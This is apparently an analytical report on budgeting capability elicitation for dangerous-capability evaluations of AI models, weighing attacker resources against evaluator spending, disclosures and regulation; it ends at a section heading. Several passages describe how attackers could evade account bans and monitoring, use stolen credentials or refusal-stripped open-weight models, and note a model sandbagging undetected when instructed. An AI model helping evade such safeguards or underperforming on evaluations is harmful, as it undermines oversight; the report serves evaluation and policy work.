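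North Korea reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on its cyber forces, although that estimate is about a decade old and RAND calls it an allegation. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate that the country stole about $2 billion in crypto in 2025, several times the older estimate of its cyber spending.

Terrorist groups have occasionally had serious money too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about 10,000 members in Japan and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. That exceeds RAND's ceiling for level 3, though the cult spread the money over several programmes and years. It killed people with its chemical weapons but apparently harmed nobody with its biological ones.

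### What $100,000 bought in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two cryptographic systems at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. That is ten times a level 2 attacker's budget and a tenth of a level 3 attacker's. It is also less than Conti's manager paid the 81-person team each month.

The first target was HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. In about 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

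The person running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Human help was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the work, notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics, which may be why the model did so well.

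The second target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Researchers study such versions to learn how strong the full cipher is. The first runs failed because the model dismissed the problem as hopeless. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and don't try, and the model rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three more substantive prompts, which mostly urged it to aim higher. After a billion output tokens, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

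That message cost almost nothing, but without it the rest of the money might have produced no result. The note telling the poetry-writing agents that near-perfect scores were possible had a similar effect. An attacker's budget is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker will achieve unless the prompt gets the model to use that budget.

The $100,000 covers tokens, not staff time. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct, though the HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. The figure is also based on two successes. Anthropic got only small improvements on some of the other ciphers it tried, so the average cost of a major discovery was probably higher.

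### The same money a year later

A budget that is too small today may be enough later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. This gives a plausible pace at which a given capability could become cheaper, although the estimate measures compute rather than token prices. The table shows what would happen if the price of equally capable runs fell that fast.

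| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hacking runs that $10,000 buys | 1,000 | About 2,800 | 8,000 |
| GEPA search of average length on such runs | $39,360 | About $13,900 | About $4,900 |
| Project the size of the HAWK attack | $100,000 | About $35,400 | $12,500 |

On these assumptions, a level 2 attacker could afford the GEPA search within two years and the HAWK project after about 27 months. If prices halved only every 16 months, $10,000 would buy about 1,700 runs after one year and 2,800 after two.

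The real change could be larger, because a newer model may also need fewer tokens for the same task, as GPT-6 Astra did on reverse-engineering problems, and may succeed where the older one failed at any price. The change could be smaller for an attacker who wants the newest model, because the table tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the price of the best model on sale.

### Getting access to the model

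An attacker who wants to use a commercial model also has to get and keep an account. The best public evidence on how hard this is comes from cases of alleged model copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

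The three developers used commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

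A later campaign was larger. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accuses operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond. The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 each day.

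A prompt search would be much smaller. If one hacking run takes 100 exchanges, a GEPA search of average length needs about 394,000, less than a day's worth of the alleged Alibaba campaign. But Anthropic can detect smaller campaigns. DeepSeek, another of the three developers, allegedly made just over 150,000 exchanges, and Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and an optimizer produces that pattern when it tests slightly different prompts on the same few tasks.

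These campaigns also sought ordinary skills such as coding and data analysis, so individual requests could look harmless. Requests for help with a cyberattack are more likely to trigger a refusal or a ban. The campaigns show that well-funded organisations can get access in bulk, but not that a criminal could keep that access while asking for dangerous help.

One effect of bans is to raise the price of each run. If a run costs r, a new account costs a, and each account lasts for n runs, the average price per run is r + a/n. Suppose an account costs $50 and lasts for 10 runs. A $10 run then costs $15, and $10,000 buys about 667 runs instead of 1,000. Refusals raise the price of each useful run further, since the attacker also pays for some runs that yield nothing.

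Monitoring is more effective when it interrupts a long run. No model tested by AISI completed the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an account shut down after 10 million would not be enough. The attacker could save the agent's notes and continue from another account, but would probably lose some progress and would have to explain the same suspicious task again.

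Attackers may also use somebody else's account. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered the use of exposed credentials feasible even for level 1 attackers. They were rating ways to steal research secrets, but a stolen password or key could also let an attacker run a model at the account holder's expense. The attacker's own budget would then be a poor guide to how many runs they could make.

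Attackers can avoid these problems by using open-weight models, which they can run on private or rented machines where the developer can't ban or monitor them. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the attack took eight hours on an H100 and cost less than $36. At that rate, $1,000 pays for more than 220 hours, and $1 million pays for about 25 H100s running for a year. Attackers can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

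Attackers might search for a prompt on an open-weight model and use a commercial one only for the final attempts. The commercial developer would see a few suspicious runs but none of the search. Since optimized prompts can carry over between models, this could work well for general procedures, such as how to explore a network. It would work less well for a task that the open-weight model never comes close to completing, because the failed attempts would provide little information for improving the prompt.

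### Searches can be shared, but runs can't

Because a prompt is free to copy, attackers can split the cost of finding it. A $39,360 search shared by 1,000 people costs each of them about $39. A level 1 attacker with $1,000 could pay that and still afford 96 long runs. Sharing doesn't make those runs cheaper, because each attacker pays for the tokens used against each target.

Cybercriminals already organise their work this way. In ransomware as a service, a core team develops the malware and affiliates pay a fee or a share of the ransom to use it. A group could sell an optimized prompt or scaffold on the same terms. Techniques also leak. In August 2021, a disgruntled Conti affiliate posted the group's internal training materials on a criminal forum, according to Gray and colleagues.

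A low-level attacker therefore has a small run budget but may benefit from an expensive search that someone else ran. The relevant search is the best one that anybody has published, sold or leaked. A security researcher or hobbyist could publish the resulting scaffold for legitimate reasons.

Many small searches can also add up to a strong one. If 100 people search independently, each with a 1% chance of finding a prompt that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. That person only has to publish the prompt once for others to use it. Real searches would not be independent, because people start from similar ideas and use the same optimizers, so the true figure would be lower.

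Pooling also has limits. A state that finds a powerful method has good reason to keep it secret, and criminals may not want to help competitors. Once a prompt is public, the developer can search its traffic for the prompt and block it, although this doesn't help with open-weight models. Prompts tend to work best on tasks similar to the ones they were optimized on, so a prompt for one kind of target may do little against another.

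States get a similar benefit from reusing their own work. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full cost, for example by assuming that an attacker must pay $500,000 for a way to break into the Chrome browser. A state that has already developed the technique can use it again for much less. A state agency could likewise reuse a prompt library it had built up over several years, and the cost of building it wouldn't appear in the budget of any one operation.

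### Attackers who can't check their work

Prompt optimizers need feedback. A hacker can get it quickly from a copy of the target, but someone making a biological weapon can get it only from slow laboratory work. If each test takes a week, running the 3,936 trials in an average GEPA search one after another would take about 76 years. Running ten at a time would still take more than seven years.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme shows that an attacker may learn that a weapon doesn't work without learning what to change. The cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning, but the cult sprayed it from trucks around Tokyo anyway. Bleek concludes that the programme had so many problems that fixing one would not have been enough. Researchers who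 interviewed members years later could not establish for certain which step had failed first.

The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult's work on chemical weapons was more successful. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the interviews, says in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel". So a lack of feedback may hinder an attacker less in chemistry than in biology.

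In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for missing experience. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

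Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it by about a quarter. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

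Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Individual usage ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the whole study, so even the heaviest user consumed less than 3% of what AISI allowed for one long hacking run. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as those without it to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

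The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants got just four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. Nobody gave the participants an optimized prompt or a scaffold, so they resemble attackers who do almost no elicitation.

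On computer-based biology tasks, AI helped novices much more. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not getting the models' best work. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

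The two studies are compatible because a computer-based task ends with an answer, whereas laboratory work also requires a person to carry the answer out and notice when something has gone wrong. A better prompt could close much of the gap that Zhang found between the models and their users, and novices wouldn't need to find that prompt themselves because prompts can be shared. It would help less when a person can't tell that their cells are unhealthy.

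### Why equal money doesn't buy an equal search

An evaluator with $10,000 can run a more extensive search than an attacker with the same budget. The evaluator can use a helpful-only model, so it loses no money to refusals and doesn't risk an account ban. For most biology tests, the evaluator also has an answer key, which an optimizer can use to score thousands of answers in the time an attacker would need to run one laboratory experiment.

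The size of the evaluator's advantage depends on the task. In biology, an attacker could optimize a prompt on published questions with known answers, but would then have to use it for practical steps that nobody has scored. An evaluator with a modest budget may therefore search more effectively than a much richer attacker. In hacking, attackers have their own verifiers, and using an open-weight model frees them from refusals and bans. The evaluator's advantage in hacking comes mostly from having the stronger model, and a budget smaller than the attacker's is much harder to justify.

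Attackers have advantages too. They can choose the easiest target, while an evaluator has to cover a whole class of targets with a limited set of tasks. Attackers also have more time. METR's evaluators were still finding fixable failures after about ten days with o1, but a level 4 operation lasts a year. During that year, attackers could adopt every new optimizer and scaffold that was published, and pay less for each run.

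The most capable states might also gain the evaluator's advantages by stealing the model's weights. They could then optimize prompts for as long as they liked without the developer seeing any of them.

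## What do evaluators spend now, and what do the rules ask?

In hacking evaluations published up to the spring of 2025, the most common measure of effort was the number of attempts at each task. Wei and colleagues compared seven of these evaluations. Four came from academic benchmarks or agents, two from system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model), and one from British and American government institutes' pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. Evaluators counted repeated attempts in five of the seven. None of the evaluators had the model revise its prompt after a failure, trained it on its own successes, or let it redesign its scaffold.

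The table covers the five evaluations with repeated attempts. The last column gives the chance of at least one success on a task that the model solves in 5% of independent attempts.

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3 | 14% |
| NYU CTF | 5 | 23% |
| o1, government test | 10 | 40% |
| o3 and o4-mini system card | 12 (calculated from 16) | 46% |
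| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | 30 | 79% |

On such a task, the same model would look almost twice as capable with Anthropic's 30 attempts as with the 10 in the o1 test. The o1 testers also let the agent work for up to 100 rounds, which may partly make up for the fewer attempts.

The comparison doesn't cover prompt work that staff did by hand, so it doesn't prove that the companies used careless prompts. But readers can't work out the search budget from a count of attempts, which describes only the run budget.

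### What testers disclosed in late 2026

Testers of the newest models have measured their effort in several other units. On hacking, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* collects OpenAI's published scores, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs. On biology, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the description of an exercise from Anthropic's latest system card, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes an outside tester's timetable, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes some of OpenAI's own tests.

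| Test | Model | Effort disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | GPT-6 Astra | Scores after one attempt and within four | noze |
| Zero Energy (simulated company network) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 runs | EconoTimes |
| Biology exercise with human participants | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 hours, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Mowshowitz |
| Outside biology assessment | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report | SecureBio |
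| Bio-Probe (predicting the results of experiments) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Turner |

None of these figures gives the size of a prompt search, but some are still useful. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. Because OpenAI published both scores for each model, readers can see that three more attempts added about 11 points for Astra and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

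OpenAI disclosed less about effort when it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It gave benchmark scores and described attacks that the model had built in expert-led tests, but did not report the number of attempts, token limits or staff hours. The omission hardly matters for that conclusion, because Astra's attack on a hardened browser worked, regardless of how many attempts failed first. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI had concluded that the model was safe.

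AISI designed the Zero Energy network to be secure, had the design reviewed, and planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If Sol also had 12 independent runs, its true success rate with that set-up could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test, so refusals from those safeguards don't explain Sol's failures.

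Some tests, such as Bio-Probe, have too little data for much prompt search. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that the academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. But that leaves very few results to divide between prompt search and a final test. If each result gave one yes-or-no question and an evaluator kept ten for the final test, the score of a model that was right half the time would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Bio-Probe is an exploratory test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that it uses to assess the danger thresholds from "additional informational assessments". An evaluator with little money for elicitation should spend it on the tests used to assess the thresholds.

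### Sixteen hours with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's biology exercise comes closer to measuring what a skilled group could get out of a model, because participants chose their prompts as they worked. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. If every participant used the full 16 hours, each scenario took 256 person-hours.

Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours of work, which participants did in 16 hours. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

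The low feasibility scores have more than one cause. Anthropic found that the model cited literature with only shallow relevance and overestimated how novel small variations were. A better prompt might or might not help with those failures. Teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic linked to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. METR would call many such failures spurious, since an evaluator or an attacker can fix a broken tool without knowing any biology. Repairing the tools and repeating both scenarios would take another 512 person-hours.

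Sixteen hours is also short compared with the months that the well-funded attacker in Anthropic's own policy could spend learning which prompts produce usable plans.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher result would have changed the decision. That also affects how much optimization is worth doing. If a feasibility score of 4 would have been enough, modestly better prompts or tools could have changed the outcome. If a score of 8 were needed, the same improvement would have made no difference, and Anthropic could reasonably have stopped where it did.

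### Disclosures about sandbagging

Anyone relying on effort figures also assumes that the model was trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model went undetected when testers told it to sandbag, or strategically underperform, on evaluations. Those tests show what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides its reasoning in coded text. Still, if a monitor misses sandbagging when it occurs, an evaluator can't infer much from the monitor finding none.

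One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the company lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

### AISI's checklist

AISI spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments and published a checklist of good practice. Researchers have to establish a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also have to prevent data leakage by keeping material from the final test out of the practice set, and account for differences between the two sets. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

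The rest covers how to elicit capabilities. Evaluators should detect and fix egregious failures, give the model appropriate tools, and try every prompting technique that could improve its performance. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them.

An auditor could check most of this, including whether a pilot study was run and whether formatting errors remained in the transcripts. The requirement to "exhaust" techniques is harder to check, because an optimizer can always write another prompt. One evaluator might consider the techniques exhausted after trying chain-of-thought and a few worked examples, while another might first run GEPA for 4,000 rollouts.

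AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge, and computing power. This is a reason to report several scores for one model, each at a different level of effort. AISI's summary of the checklist sets no budget for any of these levels.

### Can an auditor get a number from company policy?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the "High" and "Critical" levels, ties elicitation resources to those of the relevant threat actors. That is the right comparison for misuse, but an auditor couldn't check it without knowing which actor OpenAI had in mind. On RAND's scale, planning for a leading state-sponsored group instead of an individual professional hacker would raise the budget a thousandfold.

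OpenAI largely decides internally which attacker to assume. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. If the group recorded which attacker it assumed and what that attacker could spend, an auditor could work out a budget and compare it with the actual search.

OpenAI has another rule that sometimes makes a long search unnecessary. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI reached this conclusion after expert assessments and a few days of new evaluation results. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to say that the model met the threshold. A developer willing to treat a model as dangerous can act on suspicion and continue testing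 afterwards.

The shortcut can't establish that a model is below a threshold. To conclude that, as OpenAI did for Astra and the "Critical" level in biology, a company has to decide how much unsuccessful searching is enough to rule the capability out.

Once a company accepts that a model is dangerous, prompt search becomes more useful for testing its safeguards. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming, a close relative of prompt optimization, to find jailbreaks that work across many requests, then improved its defences against them. In its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is also organised around safeguards, with sections on sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use, and protections after release. OpenAI evidently has the staff and software for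 large automated searches. To use them in a capability test, it would need to run them on a helpful-only model and reward successful attacks instead of successful jailbreaks.

*Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is sensible, since a score just under a threshold is weak evidence of safety. However, it makes decisions harder to audit, because the auditor has to know how much weight the company gave a test result as well as whether more elicitation would have changed it.

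The table applies the same question to each rule.

| Rule | What it asks of elicitation | What an auditor could derive |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's checklist | Fix egregious failures and exhaust useful prompt techniques | Whether evaluators took most of the steps, but no amount |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Match resources to those of relevant threat actors | An amount, once OpenAI names the actor and that actor's budget |
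| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on novel biological and chemical weapons | Consider an attacker with millions of dollars and skilled staff | A rough attacker budget, with no conversion into rollouts |

None of the three gives a search budget directly. OpenAI's comes nearest, and adding the missing figures would take OpenAI only a few lines.

Planned safety cases could lead developers to disclose the size of their prompt searches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability would have to defend the strength of the search, which is difficult without stating how large it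 was.

### What the law adds

The European Union and California have given AI companies' safety frameworks some legal force. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

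OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both laws. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Whether a company can be fined for breaking its own framework depends on what it promised there. If it promised at least 4,000 rollouts of prompt optimization on every deciding test and ran 400, an auditor could prove the breach. But a company that promised resources appropriate to the relevant actor could argue that 400 were enough. California's law may therefore give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, unless regulators ask for figures. It is also unclear what legally counts as a violation.

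SB-1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model if the fine-tuning stayed within a specified compute threshold. Wei and colleagues cite the bill as one reason to measure what an attacker can do with a fixed amount of compute. They also note that American courts may consider foreseeable modifications when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm. A developer whose evaluators never tried a well-known technique that needs little compute might find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen its use.

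### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to elicitation. That would be its lowest score in any area, compared with 75% for risk governance. SaferAI suggests that governance can borrow from established industries, while analysing the risks of frontier AI may need methods that are still under development.

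Companies often used vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, an auditor can't say how sure a company must be that its search didn't miss a dangerous capability. A company that accepts a 5% chance of a miss needs a much smaller search than one that accepts 0.1%.

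SaferAI scored whether companies had written commitments, not how good they were, and the scoring involved judgment. A company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. Anthropic's score of 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy. SaferAI also criticised companies for weakening commitments without logging the changes. Anthropic has since answered part of that criticism in its August 2026 risk report, which has a section on changes to the policy, including revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An auditor still has to check which version of the policy applied when the company ran a test.

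### The companies' side

Longer searches can be very expensive at current prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a run that used its full 50-million-token limit would cost between $400 and $2,000, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Five such runs on each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges would cost between $142,000 and $710,000. A GEPA search of average length, with 3,936 rollouts of that size, would cost at least $1.6 million.

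These are upper estimates. AISI's runs with the same limit on earlier models cost about $10 on average. Many runs probably stopped well before the limit, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. A developer testing its own model pays for computing power instead of the list price. The gap between $10 and $2,000 shows that a token limit is a poor guide to the bill, so evaluators should report how many tokens they used as well as the limit they set.

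Time may limit evaluators more than money does. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report a week later, on 13 November, four days before the release.

Extra machines can't remove all the delay, because GEPA uses one prompt's failures to write the next. Suppose a hacking run takes three hours and the search writes 64 new prompts, as GEPA did on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B. Each revision needs one round of runs with the old prompt and another with the new one. The search would take 384 hours, or 16 days, even if all the runs in a round happened at once, and validation would add more time. An evaluator could save time by searching on shorter tasks or revising several prompts in parallel.

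Short access periods can still be productive. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards. It also found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests to help evade screening, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. A developer could also keep searching for better prompts after release, at least with a closed model that it can withdraw. OpenAI (2026) keeps a change log for Astra's system card and amended the card at least twice in September, so it could add later elicitation results there.

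Companies also have good reason not to publish their best methods, since attackers could copy them. But a company can report the size of a search without revealing the prompts. Reporting "GEPA, 4,000 rollouts, 50 million tokens per run" would help an attacker very little. This is especially true of failed searches, which are the ones that inability arguments rely on.

Reporting a success is riskier, even without details. An attacker who knows that a model has already completed a task has more reason to keep trying, and can tell the model that it has succeeded before. Similar encouragement helped in the AES project.

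Outside assessors could see details that are withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under agreed procedures for disputes and publication. If OpenAI extended the pilot to dangerous-capability tests, the assessors could read the prompts and failed transcripts, check whether the budget matches the assumed attacker's resources, and publish only the figures and their verdict.

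## How should an evaluator set the budget?

No law or company policy yet sets a numerical budget for prompt search, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. Researchers have proposed several rules, which can give very different budgets for the same model.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has spent $20,000 on prompt search and attempts, and the model solves 43% of held-out hacking tasks. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the score reaches 50%. So far, the score has risen by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Is $20,000 enough?

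### Match the adversary's spending

For misuse, the natural rule is to spend as much as the attacker would. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) of OpenAI estimates that safety evaluations typically have budgets under $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on running a model. The $100 figure is more plausible for a single task than for a whole test, since five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges cost roughly $3,550.

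Nobody knows the attacker's budget, but on a curve like the one in the example, misjudging it by a factor of two changes the predicted score by only 3 points. Misjudging it by a factor of a hundred, the difference between the budgets of RAND's professional hacker and its major criminal group, changes the score by 20 points. So the evaluator needs to pick the right kind of attacker, but the exact dollar amount matters much less.

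If the attackers want a profit, the evaluator can estimate their budget from the curve. In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) describes choosing the level of spending on an agent that best trades off score against cost. Suppose a ransomware group plans 100 attacks, and each success brings in $16,700 on average. One extra percentage point of success is then worth $16,700 to the group. If the success rate rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, a group that has spent x dollars gains 10/(x·ln 10), or about 4.34/x, points from the next dollar. It should stop when the next dollar spent brings in only one dollar, which happens at about 4.34 × $16,700, or $72,500. With 1,000 planned attacks, it should stop at about $725,000.

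This calculation doesn't work for a state or a terrorist group, because profit isn't their aim. An evaluator could also rarely afford to match a state's $10 million. Brown suggests projecting scores to higher budgets, but concedes that the only way to be sure how an agent will behave after a month is to run it that long.

### Spend until the curve flattens

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators, at a minimum, raise the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. An auditor can check this from the results without knowing anything about the attacker. In the invented case, however, an evaluator following this rule would keep spending until the score reached 100%, which would take about $10 billion if the line stayed straight.

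Some real curves behave similarly over the range tested. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress through simulated attacks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, with no observed plateau. METR points out that "score at the plateau" has no clear meaning for such a curve.

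Scores can also still be rising steeply when the last increase in budget adds only a small gain. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 1.3 points on TerminalBench by raising the limit from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. On a log scale, that is about a seventh of a tenfold increase, so the gain is roughly 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain of 0.3 points between 16 and 30 million tokens is about 1 point per tenfold increase, the level they treat as weak growth.

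False plateaus are a bigger danger, because they end the search too early. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave five models increasing budgets in four domains and forced the agents to keep working until the budget was gone. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Each budget used a fresh run, so a longer run could fail by chance where a shorter one had succeeded. A single run at each budget was therefore not enough to locate the plateau. A fall in the score also offers little reassurance, since an attacker with a verifier can stop at the first success.

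Evidence of a plateau also covers only the kind of task and spending that the evaluator tested. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success on Cybench rose with spending, while extra budget produced no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Wei and colleagues' agent eventually stopped improving with extra rounds, but prompt refinement still helped. An evaluator who wants to claim saturation should therefore show it separately for run length, number of attempts and prompt search, and with more than one optimizer.

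### Find the smallest informative budget

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". The idea is to raise the compute until the range of tasks the model can solve at all stops growing. Below that budget, a failure may only mean that the run was too short.

Reach can stop growing while the average score continues to rise. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, so a model that goes from solving a task in two runs out of five to solving it in four improves its average but not its reach. This threshold excludes lucky successes, which is sensible for comparing models, but a dangerous-capability test may need to count them. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, five runs have only about a 2% chance of producing at least two successes. The evaluator would nearly always record the task as out of reach, even though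 an attacker making 100 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

The budget also has to match the task and the model. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. That is 20 times AISI's limit for long hacking challenges. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving.

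In the invented case, the evaluator could use this rule to set the length of each run, but not to decide how hard to search for a prompt. The rule is best used as a minimum.

### Fix failures until new kinds keep appearing

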